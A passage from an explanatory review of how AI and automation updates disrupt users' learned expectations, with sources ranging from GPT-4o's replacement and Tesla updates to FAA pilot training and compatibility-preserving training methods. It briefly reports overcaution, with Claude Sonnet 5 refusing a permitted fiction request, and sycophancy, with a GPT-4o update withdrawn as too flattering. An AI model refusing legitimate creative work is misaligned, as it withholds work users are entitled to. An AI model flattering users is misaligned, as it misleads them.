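At ten uses a day, the first user would take 25 days to catch up and the second 100, by which time the developer might have replaced the model again. The estimates in the half-step rows are the least certain, because they extend a result from ten-trial tasks to hundreds of uses. People who give recent results more weight would adapt sooner. Under a delta rule that moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, they would need only about four checked results, however much earlier experience they had.

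People may have little reason to lower their trust in an AI unless they can check its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people relied less on an unhelpful language model when they learned the correct answers. Even with this feedback, the model persuaded people who were unsure of their own answer 61% of the time. In the final trials of an experiment without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time.

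In the same experiments, newcomers already relied heavily on the AI on the first trial (83% in one experiment), which complicates comparing them with experienced users. If newcomers also trust the AI too much, the experienced user's initial mistake is not negative transfer. The two groups could still differ later, in how quickly they revise their trust. A newcomer who expects 95% success, but whose belief carries the weight of only two uses, would on average need one checked result to lower that estimate to 90%. A user with 100 past uses would need 50, and would meanwhile keep missing errors that the newcomer had begun to look for.

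The outcome therefore depends on how much weight people give their experience of the old version, which these experiments do not measure. They introduced faults, altered an adviser's reliability or changed the task, but did not present the AI as a new version. People who know that a model is new might discard most of what they had learned, or assume that it is better and trust it more. Telling people about an update may itself affect their trust, since Solomon and colleagues cite a study in which doing so helped to repair trust after failures. To measure the weight people give their earlier experience, researchers could have them use one version for a long time, replace it with a less reliable one, and count how many errors, confirmed by checking, they need to see before they trust it no more than newcomers do.

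## Reports from users of updated chatbots and cars

Users have less time to revise their trust in a system when it changes often, and Google's users now have little time. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes the pace of releases in the company's line of fast, cheap models, and Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Google planned new models and updates almost every month. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that the pace was still increasing in November 2026, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon.

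Release dates only roughly show how often a user's system changes. A company may keep older models available after a release, and it can change a model without renaming it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to trace the history of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During that time OpenAI updated the model under the same name, and in April 2025 withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

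### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. It later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt their existing uses and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

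Users may complain about a replacement because their expectations are out of date, because the new product is worse, or because they miss a style they liked. Only the first kind of complaint can reflect negative transfer. A worse product would also give new users trouble, and someone who misses the old style may still get equally good results from the new product.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% mentioned an emotional attachment to it. Some users said they had spent a long time learning the model's quirks, refining their prompts and building their work around its output. One user who had treated it as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

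These users clearly had mental models and workarounds that an update could make useless. But negative transfer requires an old prompt to produce worse results than a newcomer's prompt would, as happened when Jahani and colleagues ran DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. If a carefully refined prompt merely stops helping, its owner is no worse off than a newcomer. Lai's posts do not allow a comparison between users' old prompts and newcomers' prompts.

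Many of the posts described GPT-5 as a worse product, less creative and less reliable for complex professional work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments on the change, quotes someone who said the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Another commenter thought it was better than the old model at some tasks. If the complaints were accurate, new users would have met the same faults.

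Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to sort them by topic and by the reasons they included. Of the posts with enough text to classify, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each could fall into up to two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
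| Interaction style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Personalised support and a history of working together, the category closest to learned ways of working, was the least common of the six named reasons. It applied to 2,597 posts, and 1,627 of them also cited trust or a relationship. The other 970, about 4% of all posts that gave a reason, did not. Even these posts show only that people valued what they had built up with GPT-4o, not that it led them into errors with GPT-5.

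The table also shows that many people objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. Lai found the same objection in the first days of the protest, when 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Someone can object to losing a choice even if the new model suits them.

It is less clear whether the newer models had lost the style that people missed. Many #keep4o users called these models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that they had lost empathy and suggests that the protest was closer to grief over a lost attachment than to a judgement about capability. But users who had grown used to the old wording might still miss it, even if a newer model expressed as much empathy in different words.

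### Do complaints follow every release?

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared the mood of 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots before and after each new model. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, and users complained of broken writing and coding workflows as well as the loss of a companion. After Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points. If outdated expectations caused much of the anger at GPT-5, other major releases such as Claude 4 should have provoked similar complaints, since they also changed a familiar system.

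Changing a model is therefore not enough to cause a backlash. Claude 4 came out with the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool that many users welcomed, whereas OpenAI had removed a familiar model. Some Claude users may still have had trouble with old habits, but enthusiasm for the new tool outweighed any complaints.

The largest rise in negative posts, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek R1. The number of posts that mentioned only a DeepSeek model grew from 119 to 2,253 as new users arrived, and many people complained about errors and downtime. Most of the new users had probably not used an earlier DeepSeek model, so they had few old habits that could cause mistakes. Even a large wave of complaints after a release is therefore weak evidence of negative transfer.

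### Workarounds that stopped working in 2026

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users hoped to keep using it through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use the company's models. But on 17 February 2026, OpenAI also removed the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, according to Wu. People who had adapted to the model's behavior in 2025 could no longer get exactly that model, even through the API.

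*I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026), an Android Authority article, describes a workaround that stopped working. Grush uses Claude to develop fiction. When Claude hesitated over a sensitive subject, explaining the purpose of the request had usually been enough. Then Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story in which aliens produce documents that cast doubt on religious history, and explaining the purpose did not change the result.

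A newcomer making the same request would presumably have been refused too, and would not have known to explain the purpose. Grush's experience did no harm here beyond the time spent explaining. The product had become worse for this kind of writing, or at least less predictable. When Grush repeated the prompts in a new conversation, Sonnet 5 wrote the story without objection. The refusal may have been partly a matter of chance, like many of the single bad answers in Xu and Wu's tests.

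Grush's wider experience is somewhat better evidence of a real change. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had handled dozens of prompts, including sensitive ones, without trouble. In a poll attached to the article, half of the 168 votes came from readers who had noticed Claude pushing back harder at least once or twice, and 39% came from readers who had seen no problem. But people who open an article about Claude getting worse are more likely than other users to have had trouble with Claude.

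### Cars that change overnight

Carmakers can also change a car after people have learned to drive it, by sending it new software over the internet. In May 2018, Tesla updated the Model 3's brakes this way after the magazine Consumer Reports had measured a stopping distance of 152 feet from 60 miles per hour. The car stopped in 133 feet when the magazine tested it again. Drivers who still expected the longer distance would only have left extra room, but an outdated expectation would have been dangerous if the update had lengthened the stopping distance.

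Updates to driver assistance are harder to learn because they change what the car does by itself. In October 2015, Tesla added Autopilot to cars people already owned, with software that could steer, change lanes and control speed. *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) reported that some owners immediately tested it by taking their hands off the wheel.

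*Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) surveyed early owners about the update. Of 109 Autopilot users, 78.9% had read the release notes and 74.3% had used online forums to learn about it, but 62.4% had still seen the car do something unexpected. At least 45 of the 109 must therefore have both read the notes and seen unexpected behavior. In about three-quarters of the reported incidents, the car had trouble detecting its lane, and it sometimes swerved or tried to cross into oncoming traffic.

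These surprises probably had little to do with old habits. The owners had never used an earlier Autopilot, and a car that swerves across a lane would surprise a newcomer too. In *Autonomous driving systems*, Endsley (2017) recorded six months with a Tesla Model S and found similar problems, including mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes and difficulty forming a mental model of the automation. Pilots had reported the same kinds of trouble decades earlier. Endsley's study follows a single driver, who was also a researcher looking for such problems, but it suggests that people can misunderstand a car's automation even without an update.

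Drivers who already know a system have more to unlearn when it changes. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on 2024 interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates but needs constant supervision. Several had learned where they could trust it. One used it only on a stretch of road where it was known to perform well, and another avoided using it on city streets because it made more bad decisions there.

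One driver in the interviews had to rebuild trust after each update by watching what the system could and could not do. Others needed time to adjust, and one noticed fewer cases of the car braking for no reason. Starting again takes some effort, but it is a sensible response to an update because it makes the driver more like a newcomer, which reduces the risk of negative transfer.

Some workarounds could cause trouble if drivers kept using them after an update. When the car hesitated at an intersection, two of the drivers pressed the accelerator to get it moving. If an update fixed the hesitation, the same press might send the car forward too fast. The fix would then create a new risk only for experienced drivers, who had learned the workaround. Nobody in the interviews reported such a mistake.

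An update can also reduce distrust. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) quotes a Tesla driver who did not trust Autopilot to change lanes because it often chose the wrong one. After an update, the car asked for confirmation before each change, so the driver could test the feature at little risk. The driver began to let it suggest lane changes and gained confidence as the trips went smoothly.

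The most direct evidence on how knowledge of an old system affects understanding of a new one comes from Kim's (2024) dissertation on driver-assistance systems, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*. Drivers understood a new system better where its features matched those of the system they knew, and had difficulty where the two were inconsistent, as Osgood's theory predicts. However, Kim measured drivers' understanding and confidence, and a driver who misunderstands a feature may still drive safely. The difficulty would be negative transfer only if people who had never used the first system understood the second one better.

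Some reported problems are plainly faults in the update. In September 2018, an update left some Tesla owners without Autopilot, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Latest Update Killed Some Vehicles' Autopilot* (2018). Mohanty and colleagues recount a more dangerous case from September 2023, when a car running a new test version of Full Self-Driving swerved towards a highway median at high speed. The driver intervened in time, and several others reported similar behavior. The car would have swerved the same way with a driver new to the system. Experience with the previous version could have made a driver slower to take over, but the reports contain no evidence either way.

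### Why hospitals produce fewer stories

A doctor may have no way to see that a diagnostic system has changed, whereas a driver is likely to notice a car swerving. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details and accepts the system's diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor cannot tell which diagnosis is right, because a newer version is not necessarily more accurate on a given case.

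In Hatherley's hypothetical case, the doctor knows that something has changed because two patients match. Real patients rarely match, so a doctor would usually attribute a different answer to a difference between the patients. This may help explain why discussion of clinical updates relies on hypothetical cases, while chatbot users have posted thousands of complaints.

In a second example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system but update their copies separately with local data. A doctor who works at both could get different diagnoses for identical patients. This resembles mixed-fleet flying, but pilots know which aircraft they are in and have studied the differences. The doctor sees the same product name at both hospitals and may not know that the copies differ.

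### What complaints leave out

People can complain only about changes they notice, and the most harmful form of negative transfer is hard to notice. Suppose an update gives a chatbot a tone that 1,000 users dislike and also introduces errors on a subject where another 1,000 users trust it. Everyone in the first group notices the tone, but only 20 in the second discover an error. If one in ten of them posts about it, there will be 100 complaints about tone and two about errors, although both changes affected the same number of people.

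Misplaced distrust is even less likely to appear in complaints, because users who check needlessly find nothing wrong to report. Users are more likely to report problems caused by outdated actions, such as reusing a prompt that suddenly produces worse results, because they can see the output change.

Users can also complain about changes that never happened. Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment often reported that the model had changed when it had not. Complaint counts could therefore overestimate changes in visible qualities such as tone and underestimate errors in areas where users trust the system.

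The people who post are not typical users. The 1,482 posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the users in Wu's sample wrote almost ten posts each on average. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that Reddit users are probably more technically engaged than most. Among the Tesla owners in Dikmen's survey, 94% rated their computer skills as above average or expert. Such people may notice changes sooner and adapt to them faster. Users who adjusted to GPT-5 quickly had little reason to write about it, so the posts cannot show what share of users had trouble.

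Even a fall in complaints can have several explanations. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Reddit users complained less about lost features and unreliability than they had after GPT-5. The new model may have been better, or users may have learned how to work with it. Some of the angriest users may also have stopped using ChatGPT or posting about it.

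## Evidence on training, notices and compatible updates

Complaints are a poor guide to whether a remedy works, as they are to the problem itself, because a notice can calm users without preventing their errors. To show that a remedy works, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who did not. Most remedies proposed by regulators and AI researchers have not been tested this way, so their value has to be judged from less direct evidence.

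### How the FAA rates differences

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the least training that an airline may give to a pilot who already flies a related aircraft. It rates each difference between the two aircraft from A to E. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the Boeing 767 explains the scale:

| Level | Minimum training | Kind of difference | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
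| A | Reading a bulletin or manual revision | Minor, and safe to forget | None |
| B | Lecture, video or computer lesson | Systems work similarly, but pilots must understand the difference | Oral or written exam, or computer self-test |
| C | Interactive lessons or a device that reproduces particular systems | Pilots must master an individual system, procedure or task | On a similar device |
| D | Training device or basic simulator that reproduces manoeuvres in real time | Pilots must combine several skills | On a similar device |
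| E | Advanced full flight simulator or the aircraft | Large differences, usually in handling | In the simulator or aircraft |

The FAA rates training and checking separately, so D/C means level D training and a level C check. The most demanding single difference sets the level for the whole course.

A pilot who moves from the 767-200 to the 767-300 needs only A/A. Moving from the 757, a separate type, to the 767-200 takes B/B if both aircraft have their original displays. But moving from the 767-200 to the 767-400ER takes D/C, although the two are variants of one type. This supports Raulf's point that the legal categories are a poor guide to similarity.

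The FAA compares 23 design items between the 757 and the 767. Thirteen of them, including items in the flight controls, hydraulics and fire protection, involve a change of procedure. All 13 have a B rating, so a pilot can learn about them from a lecture. That may be enough for differences that pilots have time to think about. But in the experiments on time pressure, people who had learned and practised new rules still reverted to the old response when they had to hurry. A written exam on the new procedures doesn't test whether pilots can apply them in time.

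The scale also prescribes the most realistic practice for the largest differences, whereas Osgood's theory predicts the most interference when a familiar cockpit requires a different response. The FAA partly allows for this. Its B rating for the 757 and 767 assumes that an airline operates both aircraft the same way, and pilots may need level C training if the airline's policies for the two aircraft differ.

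The FAA bases its recent-experience requirements for the 767 on cockpit displays. Pilots who alternate between different displays must complete at least two flights with each every 90 days, in the aircraft or a simulator. If they cannot, they may substitute reviewing manuals and practicing on a computer, but not for two consecutive periods. The requirement does not apply to pilots whose 757s and 767s have similar displays, though their proficiency checks should still alternate between the two types. Lyall and Wickens found more negative transfer after a longer gap, which supports having a limit but does not show that 90 days is the right one.

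Decades after the first 767 entered service, a draft revision would add training on how the automatic throttle behaves when pilots of the 767-400ER abandon a landing, which shows how hard it is to complete such a list. The draft would require this in initial, transition and recurrent training, but it does not mention differences training, the course for pilots who already fly another 767.

### The 737 MAX training decision

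The FAA evaluated the 737-8, the first of the MAX models, in August 2016, according to the FAA's *FSBR B737 Rev 19 Draft 1*. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record lists an internal Boeing email of 16 August with the subject "MAX Differences Training approved at Level B!!!!!" Level B training allowed pilots of the previous model to qualify on the MAX without practising in a simulator.

The training level was only part of the problem, because no course can teach a difference that the manuals leave out. Even a lecture could have told pilots that pulling back on the column would not stop MCAS, the automatic trim function involved in the two crashes. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) explains that new engines had changed the aircraft's handling and that Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Level E usually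 corresponds to differences in handling, so a function that hides such a difference also removes an obvious reason for simulator training.

AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* reported that an early FAA draft after the accidents required ground training on how MCAS works, how it can fail and what alerts the crew would see, but no simulator session. AIN (2020) reported that by October 2020 a new draft required every pilot to experience MCAS activating in a full flight simulator, during a stall or near-stall flown by hand.

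By then, the FAA had evaluated the training with foreign regulators and with airline pilots of varied experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union. According to the Federal Register (2020), the regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed both ground and simulator training. The FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022) ties the training to a particular version of the flight control software and covers the differences in moving from the 737-800 to the 737-8 and back. The FAA's *N 8900.569* also describes extra simulator training for pilots of the previous 737 generation, because that generation has similar trim and warning systems.

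Simulator practice makes sense when a difference between aircraft versions leaves pilots only seconds to act. But Boeing also changed the MCAS software, and pilots now knew that the function existed, so the aircraft's later safety record cannot show how much the training contributed.

### Keep it the same, or make it plainly different

Designers can sometimes avoid training. After their experiment with swapped keys, Besnard and Cacitti advised designers either to keep controls the same or to make the new ones plainly different. They also argued that warnings are not enough, because their participants knew about the change and still made errors.

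The experiment only modestly supports this advice. Every participant received the warning, so we cannot tell how many errors, if any, it prevented. The case for plainly different controls is weak too, because the students with new icons had also switched to a different input device.

Lyall and Wickens also favoured making procedures the same. The text-editor studies suggest that making everything look new would keep users from applying knowledge that is still useful. It would be better to change the appearance of only those controls whose function has changed.

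The 737 MAX shows a danger in keeping updates compatible with what users already know. Boeing kept the handling the same by adding a function that changed what the control column did. An updated system can feel familiar because its designers have moved the differences to parts that users seldom check.

### Penalising new errors

A developer retraining an AI model can keep its behavior familiar by discouraging errors that the old model did not make. Bansal and colleagues proposed doing this by changing the loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

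total loss = *L* + λ × *D*

- *L* is the ordinary loss. It is larger the less probability the new model gives to the correct answer.
- *D*, which they call dissonance, equals *L* if the old model got the case right and zero if it did not.
- λ (lambda) is a weight that the developer chooses. At zero, training ignores the old model.

Suppose the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If λ is 2, the total loss is 1.53 for a case that the old model got right and 0.51 for one it got wrong. Cases the old model got right therefore count 1 + λ times as much as cases it got wrong.

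The same arithmetic explains why compatibility can reduce performance. The more training concentrates on cases the old model already got right, the less it concentrates on cases where the new model could improve on it. When Bansal and colleagues raised λ on their three prediction tasks, performance fell little with the first improvements in compatibility, but considerably more at high compatibility.

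They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, either on all inputs or only on those the old one got right. Both methods worked less well. Imitating the old model on all inputs copies its mistakes. Even when its answers are right, its confidence in them may be unreliable, and imitation copies that too.

Giving up some accuracy for compatibility makes more sense when each version will be used only briefly before it is replaced. Suppose Marvin's developer can choose between two updates. One is right 85% of the time, but a third of its errors fall where players trust it. The other is right 82% of the time but makes no new errors. Players who keep the old rule earn 2.2 cents per decision with the first and 3.2 with the second. Once they learn where the update errs, they earn 3.4 and 3.28 cents. If learning this takes 20 decisions with either update, the more accurate one is 20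 cents behind by then. It gains 0.12 cents per decision after that, so it needs about 167 more decisions to catch up.

### Fitting the update to one user

A new error harms only users who meet that kind of case. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's accuracy from 70% to 90% for moles in general but lowers it to 60% for those on the face. To prevent this, Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight in training to cases from one user's history, to cases in that history that the old model had got right, or to both. They tried eight combinations of weights and used held-out data to choose the best one for each user.

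The test of the method used records of students answering questions and a model that predicted whether each answer would be correct. Results were measured by the area under a graph of accuracy against compatibility, so a gain means that the model loses less accuracy by staying compatible. The average gain over a penalty that treated everyone alike was about 20%. The gain was over 300% for one student, but the median for the ten students listed was only about 10%, and the method did slightly worse for three of them.

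Personalisation tended to help most in this test when a student's records differed most from everyone else's. But each of these students had more than 500 recorded answers, which a new customer would not have. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones. The main limitation is that the "users" were the students whose answers the model predicted. None of them relied on its predictions, so the test did not measure whether personalised updates prevent mistakes.

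Giving each user a different model could also mean that two doctors in one hospital get different advice about the same patient, like the doctor in Hatherley's example who works at two hospitals.

### Correcting a language model with an adapter

Retraining a whole language model for compatibility would be expensive, so Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that fits a model to one task. They started with an ordinary adapter for the new model and trained it further. For each token (a word or part of a word), they trained the adapted model to match the new model's probabilities if it predicted the token correctly, and the old model's if it didn't.

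On the HellaSwag test, the adapter reduced negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% of all questions to 6.1%, a fall of about 40%. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The higher accuracy may explain some of the drop in flips, but not all of it, because total errors fell by only about a quarter.

Matching the old model where the adapted model is wrong also helps when neither version can answer correctly, because the new one is more likely to repeat a mistake that users have learned to handle.

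The method worked less well when the new model was much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it reduced negative flips on school maths problems by only 2% and lowered accuracy from 30% to 27%. Phi 1 had solved very few of these problems, so the method had few correct answers to preserve. Echterhoff and colleagues also did not test updates that change how a model divides text into tokens, as Llama 3 did. The method suits a company that adapts a model it can download, but not a customer with access only to a chatbot.

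### Sending risky cases back to the old model

A developer can also keep the old model running and use it for questions the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of questions, ranked by signals that compare the two models. Choosing the same number of questions at random would have caught about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and test | Negative flips caught | Change in accuracy (points) |
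|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school maths | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Sending a question back to the old model can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the Gemma test, doing so corrected five of the 17 negative flips but lost about two answers that the new model had got right. In the Llama test, the gains and losses cancelled out.

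On the maths problems, the new model's confidence was a better signal and would have caught 40% of the flips, but it would have caught none in the Gemma test. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose them in advance. Running two models also costs more, and users would face a mixture of old and new behavior without knowing which model had answered.

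### Showing people what changed

The simplest remedy is to tell users that the system has changed. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves as evidence that even a bare notice can help repair trust after an AI has failed, though they give no figures. But a notice that restores trust would do harm if the update had not fixed the fault.

Solomon and colleagues' own experiment, with the software agent that collected coloured balls, compared a notice with three kinds of demonstration. One group learned only that the agent had been updated. The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on a board where the agents' scores differed most.

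The board with the largest difference was the most useful for judging an update as a whole, especially a harmful one. The final agents of the group shown this board scored 9.8 on average, compared with 9.0 for the random-board group and 8.1 for the notice group. However, the notice group could not reject updates, so its score does not measure how well people judge an update from a notice alone.

People's opinions would not have identified the best demonstration. Overall satisfaction was similar in the three groups, and those who saw the corrected board gave it higher marks for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. That group also did better in the narrower case where an update was an improvement, making the right choice 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the group that saw the largest difference.

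Finding the most revealing board was easy because the software could score both agents exactly. A chatbot's developer has no such score for most conversations, and one striking example might mislead people about the rest. The experiment also took only about 25 minutes, too little time for firm habits to form. It shows that well-chosen examples help people judge an update, but not whether they help people give up an outdated habit.

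### Objections to explaining an update

Hatherley argues that update opacity affects experts too, since even someone who inspects a model may be unable to tell why an update changed its output. Hatherley finds a weakness in each of the proposed remedies:

| Remedy | Objection |
|---|---|
| Explanations of the current model's outputs | They do not cover the previous version, and may make a wrong output look convincing |
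| General reports on the model | Developers often fail to revise them, and they are too broad for particular decisions |
| Testing the new version's accuracy | A more accurate system can still lead its users into more errors |
| Explanations of why two versions differ | They would only approximate the real reasons and would give users more to read |
| "Update cards" listing what changed | Developers could not keep up with frequent updates, and the cards would not explain the model's reasoning |
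| More compatible updates | They limit improvement, and some conditions, such as sepsis, have no agreed test for what counts as correct |

For negative transfer, the practical objection to update cards is more serious than the philosophical one. The doctor in the readmission example did not need to know why the new version misjudged elderly patients. A warning on the card, "less reliable for patients over 70", would have been enough, but the developer would have had to discover the weakness first, and the doctor would have had to read the card. Bansal and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about retraining users. Updates may come too often for repeated courses, and it may be impossible to summarise their effects in terms that people understand.

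Hatherley also considers whether it is unfair to demand explanations from software when human experts change their minds without giving any. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and that one software update can affect millions of decisions. Unexplained changes by people also cause trouble. For example, repeated changes to guidance on protective equipment confused doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

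Hatherley suggests that, for high-stakes decisions, systems simple enough to understand may often be the best choice until better remedies exist. An expert could compare two versions of a short decision tree rule by rule, much as Rushby's program compared two autopilots. A simple system might be less accurate, although how often is disputed. The suggestion helps little with tasks that need a large language model.

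### From fewer new errors to fewer mistakes

Researchers have precise results on how methods for making updates compatible affect models, but almost none on how they affect people. Bansal and colleagues came closest to connecting the two, because they studied both classifiers and people playing a game. But the compatible update in their game introduced no new errors, whereas the training methods only reduce the number of new errors.

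A partial reduction in new errors could still be valuable. On HellaSwag, the new model got 14% of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly wrong, and the adapter lowered that share to 8%. If an update to Marvin introduced errors at the same rates, a player who kept the old rule would earn about 0.9 cents per decision at 14% and 1.9 cents at 8%, compared with 3.2 cents before the update.

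However, this calculation assumes that players never learn. Suppose a user stops trusting the system on some kind of question after accepting three wrong answers. If 14% of trusted answers are wrong, the third error comes after about 21 answers, and if 8% are wrong, it comes after about 36. The user accepts three wrong answers either way, so the adapter only spreads them out. It would prevent mistakes if another update arrived before the third error, or if errors became so rare that the user was right to keep trusting the system. To find out which happens, researchers would have to let people form habits with an old model, then give some of them the ordinary update and others the compatible one.
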